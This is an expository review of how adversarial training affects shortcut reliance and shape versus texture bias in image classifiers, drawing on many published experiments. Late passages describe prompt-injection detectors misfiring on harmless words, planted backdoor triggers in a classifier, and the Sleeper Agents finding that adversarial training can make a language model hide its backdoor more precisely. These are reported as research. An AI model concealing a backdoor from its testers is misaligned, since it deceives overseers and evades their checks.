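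Suppose a classifier recognises rifles by their triggers. Hardly anything else in its training pictures has a trigger, so it is nearly always right, and standard training does little to make it learn other features. An adversary covers the trigger in pictures of rifles and pastes trigger-like shapes onto umbrellas and guitars, without changing the labels. A classifier that still relies on triggers misses the rifles and calls the umbrellas rifles, so its loss is high. To lower the loss, it has to use something else that separates rifles from other objects, such as the barrel, the stock and the way they fit together. If it comes to depend on the barrel, the adversary covers that too. After enough rounds, according to the argument, only a classifier that has learned what the whole rifle looks like can have a low loss.

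The argument depends on three conditions. First, the labels must still be correct for the altered pictures. Second, the rest of the rifle must be visible, and the network must be able to learn to recognize it. Third, the rest of the picture must not contain an easier guide to the label, such as a shooting range in the background.

An adversary that targets the most influential cue does not distinguish core features from spurious ones. A rifle's trigger, for example, is a real part of the object, so hiding it removes good evidence, and the classifier may rely instead on anything else that predicts the label.

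### What the remaining cues are worth

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a simple model that shows when the shooting range would win. Each cue in a picture points either to the correct class or to the other one, and the cues are independent of each other once the label is known. If a cue is right in a share ρ of the training pictures, a logistic classifier with unlimited data gives it a vote of

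ln ( ρ / (1 − ρ) )

and chooses the class with the larger total. If an adversary sets one cue at random in every training picture, that cue's vote falls to zero and the other votes stay the same.

Alavi applies this to attacks on shortcuts, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks on part of the object itself, such as a rifle's trigger. The example in the table is a picture of a rifle on a kitchen table, where the trigger, barrel and stock are evidence for "rifle" and the setting is evidence against it.

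| Cue | Right in training | Vote before the attack | Vote after training with random triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 95% | +2.94 | 0 |
| Setting | 90% | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Barrel and stock | 80% | +1.39 | +1.39 |
| Total | | +2.13 | −0.81 |

The classifier recognised this rifle before adversarial training but misses it afterwards. If the barrel and stock had predicted the correct label 95% of the time, the final total would have been about +0.7 and the training would have done no harm here. Another round of attacks that also varied the setting would leave the classifier relying only on the barrel and stock, and it would recognise the rifle again.

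Alavi proves that, in general, a classifier classifies correctly under every combination of misleading shortcuts only if the vote for the object is larger than the combined votes of all the unattacked shortcuts. Attacking one more shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst combination, but it can lower accuracy on particular ones, because a shortcut that happened to point to the right answer no longer helps. Starting with the strongest shortcut is most efficient. This supports attacking whatever the classifier relies on most, provided that the adversary can avoid attacking the object itself.

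In simulations, the theory correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy. But when Alavi altered only half of the training inputs, the attacked shortcuts kept some of their weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Attacks on real networks usually leave many pictures unaltered, so both the benefits and the side effects are probably smaller than in the table.

### Hiding parts of objects

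*A-Fast-RCNN* (Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta, 2017) introduces an adversary of this kind for an object detector, a network that locates and names the objects in a picture. For each region that may contain an object, the detector computes a grid of features, for example six cells by six. A second network, the adversary, receives this grid and predicts which cells to blank to make the detector fail. The detector trains on the partly blanked grid with the original label, and the adversary trains on the sets of blanked cells that cause the most detector errors.

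The researchers compared several ways of choosing the cells. The scores are mean average precision (a standard measure for detectors, out of 100) on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photo collection.

| Cells hidden during training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.0 |
| Random cells | 57.3 |
| The most harmful window, found by trying them all | 57.7 |
| Cells chosen by an adversary that stopped learning | 57.5 |
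| Cells chosen by an adversary that kept learning | 58.5 |

The adversary helped most when it kept adapting to the detector, as the rifle argument predicts. But the total gain was only 1.5 points, and it was uneven across classes. With a larger network, the score rose from 28.4 to 37.4 for potted plants and from 37.6 to 46.6 for bottles, but fell from 71.1 to 66.3 for sheep.

Real pictures that are difficult for the detector may be just as useful. Wang and colleagues compared their full method, which also rotates parts of the feature grid, with one that selects the hardest regions from real photographs. The full method scored higher on the 2007 collection (71.4 to 69.9) but lower on the 2012 collection (69.0 to 69.8).

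Hiding parts at random can also make a network use more of an object. Networks that learn to locate objects from picture-level labels alone tend to mark only the most telling part, such as an animal's face. *Hide-and-Seek* (Singh and Lee, 2017) hid random patches of the training pictures, so the network had to find other relevant parts when the most telling one was hidden. It then located objects in ImageNet pictures better than earlier methods did. This is good evidence that networks can learn the other parts of an object, but the method has no adversary, so it doesn't show that targeting the most telling part works better than hiding patches at random.

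Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, tested that comparison directly. In each training step, their method calculates how strongly the score for the correct class depends on each cell in the network's last grid of features. It sets the most influential cells to zero, makes the network predict the label from the rest, and updates the parameters. It measures influence by the gradient rather than by how active a cell is, because a very active cell may have little effect on the answer.

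They used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, training on three styles and testing on the fourth. A ResNet18 had an average accuracy of 79.9% with standard training, 81.2% when random features were removed during training, 82.9% when the most active features were removed and 85.2% when the most influential ones were removed. Removing the most influential features raised accuracy on sketches from 70.6% to 80.9% but hardly changed accuracy on photographs. Sketches have no colour and little texture, so this looks like the result we would expect from the rifle argument.

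The advantage disappeared in a more controlled comparison. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite that gives every method the same networks, image alterations and search for good settings. In the first round of tests, 45,900 networks were trained, and none of the eight specialised methods beat standard training's average accuracy by more than one point. That round did not include Self-Challenging, but the method does appear in a later set of DomainBed results, printed in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022).

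| Comparison | Standard training | Self-Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, Huang and colleagues, ResNet50 | 83.3% | 87.8% |
| PACS, DomainBed | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| Average of six collections, DomainBed | 70.9% | 70.6% |

Part of the difference comes from the baseline, since DomainBed's standard training does better on PACS than the standard model Huang and colleagues used. They also chose the share of features to mute by comparing accuracy on the PACS test styles. Choosing settings with pictures from the test domain can raise accuracy, as it did in DomainBed's first round, where the average for standard training rose from 67.0% to 68.9%. The original comparison with random muting may still be sound, but in these tests muting the most influential features has no detectable advantage over well-tuned standard training.

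### When too little of the object is left

An adversary that hides a bicycle's wheels leaves the label correct, but the picture may no longer contain enough to tell a bicycle from something else. Wang and colleagues found that one of their detector's new errors was labelling a wheelchair as a bicycle. They attribute this to the adversary, which had hidden bicycle wheels and left shapes that also occur in other classes. This hand-picked example doesn't show how common such errors are, but the mechanism is a problem for the rifle argument. If an adversary covers a rifle's trigger, barrel and stock together, only the wall behind it remains visible, and training on that picture teaches the classifier to associate walls with the label "rifle".

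The same problem appears when a program edits the pictures. Replacing the background behind a rifle should preserve the label, but an image generator may remove part of it or turn the rifle into something else. Researchers therefore often use a second model to check the edits, but this model sometimes accepts bad ones.

Alavi calculates how many bad edits the simple model can tolerate. Suppose that the object's cue is right in a share p of the original pictures and that a single shortcut, right in a share ρ, remains unattacked. If a bad edit reverses the object's cue but keeps the label, the classifier copes with every combination of cues as long as the share of bad edits stays below

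(p − ρ) / (2p − 1)

With p = 0.95 and ρ = 0.90, the limit is about 5.6%. If the adversary also randomises the remaining shortcut, ρ becomes 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%. A few wrong labels do the most harm when another shortcut is available, because the classifier can use that shortcut to fit them.

If the training data contain no other errors, one bad edit can be enough to stop a classifier from relying on the object. For example, every rifle in a training set might be at a shooting range and every guitar on a stage. An edit then turns one rifle into a guitar but keeps the range and the label "rifle". A classifier that has to fit every training picture can no longer rely on the object, but the setting still predicts every label. In a simulation with 1,000 training points, a single such edit reduced accuracy on the worst combination of cues to zero after 873 training steps. Alavi notes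 that limiting the size of the weights restores some tolerance for bad edits, and that one genuine picture with a misleading setting is enough to make the object useful again. Real collections usually contain some pictures like that.

### Features that the network already has

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a classifier which relies on one feature has often learned a lot about others too. The rifle argument assumes instead that a classifier which relies on triggers has not learned much about barrels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet50s on Waterbirds, the collection of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, and varied how often the background matched the bird. They then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each network classified worst,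 and tested the same networks on birds with a plain grey background.

| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst accuracy, ordinary test pictures | Worst accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

In the last row, the background perfectly predicted the label during training, so the network could have classified those images without using the bird. It still recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on grey backgrounds, which reached 95.5%. The first network had learned the features needed to recognise birds, but it gave too much weight to the background when both were present.

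These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned the features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks used only the digit and got every picture with mismatched halves wrong. But a simple classifier trained on their internal features could still tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. It did less well when the bottom half was a colour photograph of a car or truck, which are much harder to tell apart.

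This suggests an alternative to adversarial training that needs little computation. Kirichenko and colleagues keep a standard network's features fixed and retrain only the last layer, on a small set of pictures in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. This matched or outperformed more elaborate methods on the usual tests. On large ImageNet models, it reduced reliance on background and texture after a few minutes of training on one graphics processor.

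If an attack on the trigger mainly raises the weight of a barrel feature that the network already has, the classifier becomes more reliable without learning anything new about rifles. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found something similar for group DRO, a method that trains a network to do well on whichever group of pictures currently has the highest loss. Group DRO networks and standard ones had similar accuracy once their last layers were retrained, so most of the method's advantage came from better weights in the last layer. These studies include no such test of Self-Challenging or the occlusion adversary, but retraining the last layer of networks trained with either method would be an easy way to find out whether it improves the features.

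Reweighting also has limits. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that, on medical data, the method can raise the worst group's accuracy but still leaves models susceptible to spurious correlations. *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues that standard training learns core features well only when they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. When the core features are noisier, the network can end up with worse features than it started with. A barrel that is usually half hidden by someone's hands would be a noisy feature, and hiding the trigger might be necessary to make the network learn the barrel at all.

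### Another shortcut takes over

The most serious problem for the rifle argument is that real pictures contain several shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) uses a test collection, UrbanCars, with two. The task is to tell city cars (such as sedans) from country cars (such as trucks), and the shortcuts are the background and an object next to the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. Both match in about 90% of the pictures, and neither matches in 0.25%.

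The table gives accuracy on pictures with the usual mix of cues, and the change in percentage points when one or both cues are misleading. For group DRO, the researchers labelled only the background or only the object in each training picture. EIIL needs no such labels. It briefly trains a first network, infers from that network's behaviour which pictures fit the shortcut it learned, and trains the final network not to rely on that shortcut.

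| Training | Usual mix | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| EIIL, first network trained for one pass | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, first network trained for two passes | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
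| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Methods that suppressed one shortcut made the network depend more on the other. The EIIL results are the closest to the rifle argument, because EIIL targets whatever the first network uses. The shortcut it suppressed depended on how long that network had trained. After one pass through the data, the first network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time, so EIIL suppressed the background. After two passes, both figures were about 71%, and EIIL mostly suppressed the object.

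However, accuracy improved in all of these rows when both cues were misleading. Alavi's model predicts both this gain in the worst case and the losses elsewhere. "Moving the failures" therefore only partly describes the result, since any of these methods makes a network more reliable when both cues are misleading but less reliable when only the neglected cue is.

Li and colleagues could avoid trading one shortcut for another when they knew both. Their method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer on pictures with each kind of alteration, such as swapped backgrounds or swapped objects. Another classifier predicts which kind of alteration a new picture contains, and that prediction sets how much each layer counts. Last-layer retraining with labels for both shortcuts did much worse and still lost 45.2 points when both cues were misleading, so reweighting existing features was clearly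 not enough here.

UrbanCars is artificial, and its shortcuts are unusually strong. Li and colleagues also found a natural shortcut in ImageNet, where many pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. Adding a watermark to ImageNet's test pictures lowered the accuracy of one ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%. They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with watermarks pasted at random onto pictures of all classes, which corresponds to pasting triggers onto umbrellas. The drop in accuracy from adding a watermark shrank from 25.4 to 5.8 points, and reliance on texture and background hardly changed.

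When they altered texture instead, reliance on texture fell, but the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class, so the difference is three pictures. The drop in accuracy caused by random backgrounds also grew, from 5.2 to 5.7 points. Both changes go in the predicted direction but are tiny compared with those on UrbanCars. Cutout, which hides a random square in each training picture, also made little difference to any of the shortcuts on either collection. Hiding random squares may help a network find more of an object, but it does not seem to stop the network from using the background.

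Alavi's training procedure, PEEL, repeatedly attacks the classifier's strongest cue. It tries out edits, such as a new background, and measures how much each one changes the classifier's scores. It discards kinds of edit that too often damage the object, retrains the classifier on the rest, and repeats this until no edit has more effect than an irrelevant one. In one version, other models analyze the classifier's mistakes and propose the edits. With access to exact edits, this version did better on Waterbirds and UrbanCars than methods that use labels for the shortcuts. With edits made by an image generator, this version did better than standard training on five of six datasets, but worse than it did with exact edits.

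These are the best recent results for the rifle argument, and PEEL gets them by attacking the surroundings and trying to keep the object, such as the rifle, intact. Self-Challenging instead mutes the features the classifier relies on most. Neither method can deal with a shortcut that none of its edits can change. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that evaluations mostly check whether a model avoids the known shortcuts, not whether it uses meaningful features instead. How shortcuts interact is also unclear. *MiMu* (2025), a method for reducing several shortcuts at once in transformers, suggests that a weak shortcut may make a model rely less on a strong one, but leaves this for later study.

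None of these experiments tests the last part of the argument, that the classifier will learn how the parts of a rifle are arranged. A network could pass them all by detecting a barrel and a stock anywhere in the image.

### Text written to fool a classifier

People can attack a text classifier's diagnostic features by rewriting sentences and check that the label is still right. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone is injured. Contractors then tried to describe injuries that it would miss. They wrote some examples by hand and others with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. This is similar to how the adversary in the rifle example looks for the trigger.

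After the classifier was trained on these examples, the time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Performance on ordinary continuations did not get worse. Both gains are clear, but the training had included these kinds of attack. A determined person could still find a failure in under an hour, and the times are weak evidence of whether the classifier had a better concept of injury or a longer list of ways to describe one.

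Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) compared adversarial and ordinary examples more directly in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write either questions that a model would answer wrongly or questions without a model involved. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial collections but worse on a varied set of questions from other sources. Because the assignment was random, differences between the workers probably don't explain this. Questions that fool one model may include too many of the kinds that model tends to get wrong. The result fits the second view well, since the gain was largest on tests that resembled the attack.

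A classifier trained to recognise attacks can also come to rely on a diagnostic feature. Prompt injections are texts that try to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's, and they often contain words such as "ignore". *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors of such texts on 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The accuracy of leading detectors fell to about 60%, not far above guessing. The paper proposes finding the words that a detector treats as suspicious by themselves and adding harmless texts that contain them to the training data. This reduced the false alarms, which supports the part of the rifle argument about adding the cue to other objects. It doesn't show that the detector understands what an injection is, because an attacker can write one without any of the usual words.

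### Triggers that somebody planted

The classifier learns to use a rifle's trigger because it is part of the object and appears in ordinary pictures of rifles. This is different from a backdoor trigger, which works only because somebody planted it in the training data.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve triggers in an ImageNet classifier. The network learned to label any picture with a smiley pasted on it as "bullfrog" and any picture containing a fork as "cicada". Altering one training picture in 3,000 was enough to plant each pasted pattern. The eight triggers that used a pasted pattern or a change of style each fooled the network on at least 80% of pictures, while its overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Casper and colleagues note that a network trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures learns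 to associate forks with food in much the same way. Forks are at least evidence of food, whereas this network linked them to cicadas only because someone had changed the labels.

Adversarial training can remove such a rule only if the adversary finds the trigger, which need not appear in any ordinary test picture. Even then, correctly labelled examples can narrow the rule instead of removing it. For one of their triggers, Casper and colleagues relabelled pictures of wallets with a green star as orangutans. They also added the star to pictures of other objects without changing their labels, which taught the network that the star matters only on a wallet. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) report in *Sleeper Agents* that adversarial training can teach a language model to recognise its backdoor trigger more exactly, which leaves the unwanted behaviour in place but makes it harder to find.

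## Whether robust classifiers recognise objects by shape

A classifier that has learned the overall shape of a rifle should still recognise one painted all over with flowers, while one that detects patches of metal and polished wood should fail. There is some reason to expect robust models to do better on this test. Much of an object's texture consists of small differences between neighbouring pixels, which an attacker limited to small changes can alter. The attacker would have to change many pixels by a large amount to move an outline.

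### Pictures with two possible answers

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, designed the usual test. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, the family that includes ResNets.) They took 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles, from 16 categories. A style-transfer program repainted the objects with the textures and produced 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as the cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither cue:

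shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

If a network gives 30 shape answers, 45 texture answers and 25 others, its shape bias is 30/75, or 40%.

Ten people saw each image briefly, then clicked one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The images combined only objects and textures that all the tested networks classified correctly when shown separately, so the networks could recognise both the cat and the elephant skin. Shape bias also depends on the training data. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture does not predict the label, had a shape bias of 81%.

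A model can have a high shape bias and still recognise few shapes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a model that identifies 80% and 20%. Adversarial training could also raise a network's shape bias by making it worse at recognising textures. If training reduced the network's shape decisions from 20 to 16 per hundred images and its texture decisions from 60 to 8, its shape bias would rise from 25% to 67%, although it would recognise fewer shapes.

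### Early evidence for a shift towards shape

Measuring accuracy on pictures with damaged textures avoids this problem. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18s on two photo collections and tested them on copies stylised in the same way as Stylized-ImageNet. Robust models are less accurate on ordinary photographs, so as a control Zhang and Zhu undertrained a standard network until its accuracy was similarly low. The stylised columns count only pictures that the model had classified correctly before stylisation. L∞ budgets are on the 0-to-255 scale.

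| Training | Caltech-256, ordinary | Caltech-256, stylised | Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | Tiny ImageNet, stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% | 72.0% | 7.3% |
| Standard, undertrained | 69.0% | 9.8% | 60.4% | 7.2% |
| PGD, L∞ budget 1 | 79.1% | 22.1% | 69.4% | 18.3% |
| PGD, L∞ budget 8 | 66.4% | 19.8% | 54.4% | 18.8% |
| One-step attack, budget 8 | 70.9% | 21.2% | 66.2% | 15.1% |

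All the adversarially trained models did better on stylised pictures than the standard network. The undertrained control did no better than the standard network, so low accuracy cannot explain the gain. But the gain did not depend on resistance to attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the model trained with a budget of 1 classified only 0.2% of pictures correctly under Zhang and Zhu's PGD attack, and the one-step model only 0.01%, yet both recognised at least twice as many stylised pictures as the standard network. This fits the third view, that adversarial examples can change what a network learns without making it robust.

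Zhang and Zhu also pushed every pixel towards black or white, which removes much of the texture and keeps most contours. A pixel value v between 0 and 1 becomes

½ + ½ · sign(2v − 1) · |2v − 1|^(2/p)

where p sets the strength and p = 2 leaves the picture unchanged. At p = 8, a value of 0.6 becomes about 0.83, and at p = 1,024 it is almost 1. Robust models lost less accuracy than standard ones as p increased. Here the more robust models did hold up better. Maps of the pixels that most affected a robust model's answer also followed the contours of objects, even in stylised pictures.

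Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues obtained a similar result on the full ImageNet collection in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019). Adversarial training with a one-step attack raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on stylised pictures from 6.9% to 11.1%. They also removed detail from pictures with Gaussian blur, which softens all edges, and with a median filter, which removes weak edges and noise but keeps strong edges. Blur lowered the accuracy of the standard and robust models by about the same amount. With repeated median filtering, the robust model overtook the standard one, so it seems to depend more on strong edges, such as an object's outline.

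Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with recognition by shape. Reversing an image's colours, as in a photographic negative, leaves its outlines unchanged. On such pictures, the standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 32.4% and the robust one's from 71.5% to 23.3%. The robust model kept about 33% of its accuracy, compared with 43% for the standard model, and AlexNet showed the same pattern. If the robust models relied mainly on outlines, they should have lost less accuracy than the standard ones. They seem to have depended more on colour or on which regions are light and dark. This resembles the result from Moayeri and colleagues' tinted pictures, where a colour cue unrelated to the object made classifiers more robust.

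### Robust models on the cue-conflict images

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, ran the cue-conflict test on standard versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and on robust versions trained with an L2 budget of 3. Average shape bias rose from 24.6% in the standard versions to 67.1% in the robust ones, with a similar rise in all three designs. The networks' answers matched either the shape or the texture on only 669 to 877 of the 1,200 images where the two conflicted, so each score leaves out 27% to 44% of those images.

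Chen and colleagues then removed one cue at a time. They destroyed the overall shape by cutting pictures into grids of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 patches and shuffling them. They reduced texture by using stylised pictures, pure black-and-white versions and filled silhouettes. For each design, they used only photographs that both versions of the network classified correctly, so all the figures below start from 100%.

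| Network | Scrambled | Stylised | Black and white | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 34.6% | 6.3% | 20.1% | 7.7% |
| AlexNet, robust | 16.9% | 9.1% | 35.3% | 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 49.7% | 13.7% | 43.5% | 10.2% |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 31.2% | 12.5% | 44.6% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 58.0% | 10.7% | 17.0% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 34.5% | 15.6% | 53.9% | 22.3% |

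The robust versions did worse on all the scrambled pictures and better in eight of the nine comparisons on pictures with reduced texture. The exception is GoogLeNet on stylised pictures, although the paper calls the advantage consistent. These accuracies are stronger evidence than the shape-bias scores, because a model cannot get better at recognising silhouettes just by getting worse at recognising texture.

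The robust ResNet-50 chose shape in 70.4% of its cue-conflict decisions but recognised only 22.3% of silhouettes, even though this test used 16 broad categories instead of 1,000 classes. A segmentation program drew the silhouettes without manual checks, so some may be unrecognisable to people too. The robust ResNet-50 also still recognised about a third of the pictures after their patches had been shuffled, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they take the drop on scrambled pictures as evidence that robust models rely exclusively on shape.

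Two ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which uses both clean and attacked pictures, had a shape bias of 31.8% (L2 budget of 1) and 36.9% (budget of 5), about half the robust model's 70.4%. On attacked pictures they scored 69.0% and 73.6%, about twice the robust model's 36.1%. These scores would make AdvProp a better defence than training on attacked pictures alone, a surprising result that needs to be confirmed with stronger attacks. If it is confirmed, a ResNet-50 can resist attacks well and still rely more on texture than on shape.

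### Simpler neurons

One might expect a network with a strong preference for shape to contain more neurons that respond to whole objects. Chen and colleagues found fewer. They used NetDissect, a method that compares the regions where a neuron is active with regions that people have labelled in the same pictures. (A "neuron" here is one channel of a convolutional layer, which applies the same pattern detector across the whole picture.) NetDissect computes the overlap for each of about 1,400 concepts, such as "dog", "striped" or "sky", as

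overlap = area in both regions / area in at least one region

and labels the neuron with the concept that has the largest overlap.

In GoogLeNet, adversarial training increased the number of colour detectors by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, while object detectors fell by 20% and detectors of object parts by 26%. AlexNet and ResNet-50 changed in the same direction. AlexNet lost 30 dog detectors, 13 cat detectors and 11 person detectors, and gained 40 sky detectors and 12 ceiling detectors. Its neurons also became more selective, responding to an average of 22.4 concepts instead of 26.1. The filters in AlexNet and GoogLeNet became smoother, which helps them block noise that varies from pixel to pixel. ResNet-50's filters became smoother in the first layer, but not on average across layers.

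Chen and colleagues tested how these neurons contribute to recognition by switching them off one at a time and counting how many correct shape and texture answers changed. In the standard AlexNet, the texture detectors affected nearly twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the robust AlexNet, the texture detectors affected both about equally. The robust network's preference for shape therefore doesn't seem to come from a group of specialised shape neurons. Chen and colleagues call its neurons generalists because they detect simple patterns that contribute to both kinds of answer.

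A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures, with a shape bias of 81%, also had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard network, so the change in the neurons is not unique to adversarial training. The change may partly reflect NetDissect's list of concepts, which contains many textures but no plain outlines or single lines. A neuron that detects a long curved edge could be labelled "banded" because the list has nothing closer. Chen and colleagues suggest adding such patterns. Still, the loss of 30 dog detectors is hard to reconcile with the network having learned more about dogs, and it seems to recognise them with simpler and sturdier parts.

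### How much the test pictures matter

In many cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin, the texture covers the background as well as the object, so the image contains much more texture than shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports how a standard ResNet-50 responded when only the test images changed.

| Cue-conflict images | Shape bias | Images with a shape or texture answer |
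|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Background texture removed | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Background removed, image at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| Background removed, image at quarter size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

Removing the background texture raised shape bias by 45 points without any change to the network, almost as much as the 48 points that separate Chen and colleagues' standard and robust ResNet-50s on the original images. Standard networks classified by shape most of the time once the texture covered only the object, so a shape bias of 22% doesn't mean that they can barely detect shape.

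In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) gradually faded the background texture of the images, and the shape bias of every model they tested rose. A ResNet-50 trained without labels reached nearly 100% on a white background. The measured bias also depended on the scoring method. They compared each image with one that matched its shape and one that matched its texture, instead of asking the model for a label. On images with unfaded backgrounds, a standard ResNet-50 scored this way had a shape bias of about 2%, compared with the usual 20% or so.

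In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reject the premise that adversarial training corrects a texture bias. They object that the borrowed textures still contain contours and colours, and that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. Their own test weakens one cue at a time, without putting cues in conflict, and measures how much of the original accuracy remains. It uses pictures from the same 16 broad categories, and twenty people also took it.

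| What the test weakens | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape (3 by 3 patches shuffled) | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Local shape (6 by 6 patches shuffled) | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |
| Texture (a filter that smooths surfaces) | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Colour (greyscale) | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy when the patches became small enough to break up parts of objects. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the contour of an ear, and that better training makes them less dependent on it.

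But the smoothing filter leaves much of the texture in place. By the paper's own measure, a nearly identical setting keeps about half of it, so 79.5% is not the network's accuracy without texture. The two groups also define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with small bottles as a texture, because its statistics are much the same everywhere, while Burgert and colleagues count the contours of each bottle as local shape. A network that detects bottle necks anywhere in a picture is texture-biased by the earlier definition and dependent on local shape by the later one, so part of the disagreement is about terminology.

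Burgert and colleagues compared twelve networks but no robust models, so their experiment can't show how adversarial training changes the use of cues. But if a standard network already uses the contours of parts, whether adversarial training shifts it from parts to the whole object matters more than whether it shifts it from texture to shape. Chen and colleagues' robust models lost more accuracy when the patches were shuffled, as they would if they used larger structures. But shuffling also creates straight edges between mismatched patches, and a model that relies on strong edges may be especially sensitive to those.

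The human results also make scrambled pictures harder to use as a test of understanding. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy with nine shuffled patches, presumably because one patch with a dog's face is enough to identify the dog. They know where a dog's legs should be, but they don't need that knowledge to recognise one from its face.

### A benchmark that finds no shift

Kim and colleagues redesigned both the images and the score for their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS. It uses ten classes that people recognise mainly by form, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten recognised mainly by surface, such as strawberries and cheetahs. There are 300 photographs of each. To make a shape picture, a program finds the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours as white lines on black. To make a texture picture, it cuts patches of four sizes from the object's interior and rearranges them.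 The researchers then discarded the failed pictures by hand.

People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures in the new pictures, compared with 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures in the original cue-conflict images. The convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested also did better on the new pictures. Choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, compared with 4% and 21% in the original images.

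The new score measures each cue separately. The network ranks all the possible labels from most to least likely, and

sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct label)

If the correct label ranks first for one picture, second for another and hundredth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50, so a network gets partial credit when the correct label ranks near the top but not first. Dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity gives a shape preference, which is similar to the old shape bias. The separate sensitivities show whether a higher preference comes from better use of shape or worse use of texture.

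Kim and colleagues applied both tests to 12 robust ResNet-50s, seven with L2 budgets from 0.05 to 5 and five with L∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The table shows the standard network and the robust networks with the smallest and largest budgets of each kind.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias, cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.564 | 0.569 |
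| L2, ε = 0.05 | 27% | 0.668 | 0.550 |
| L2, ε = 5 | 74% | 0.432 | 0.506 |
| L∞, ε = 0.5/255 | 41% | 0.607 | 0.539 |
| L∞, ε = 8/255 | 74% | 0.531 | 0.504 |

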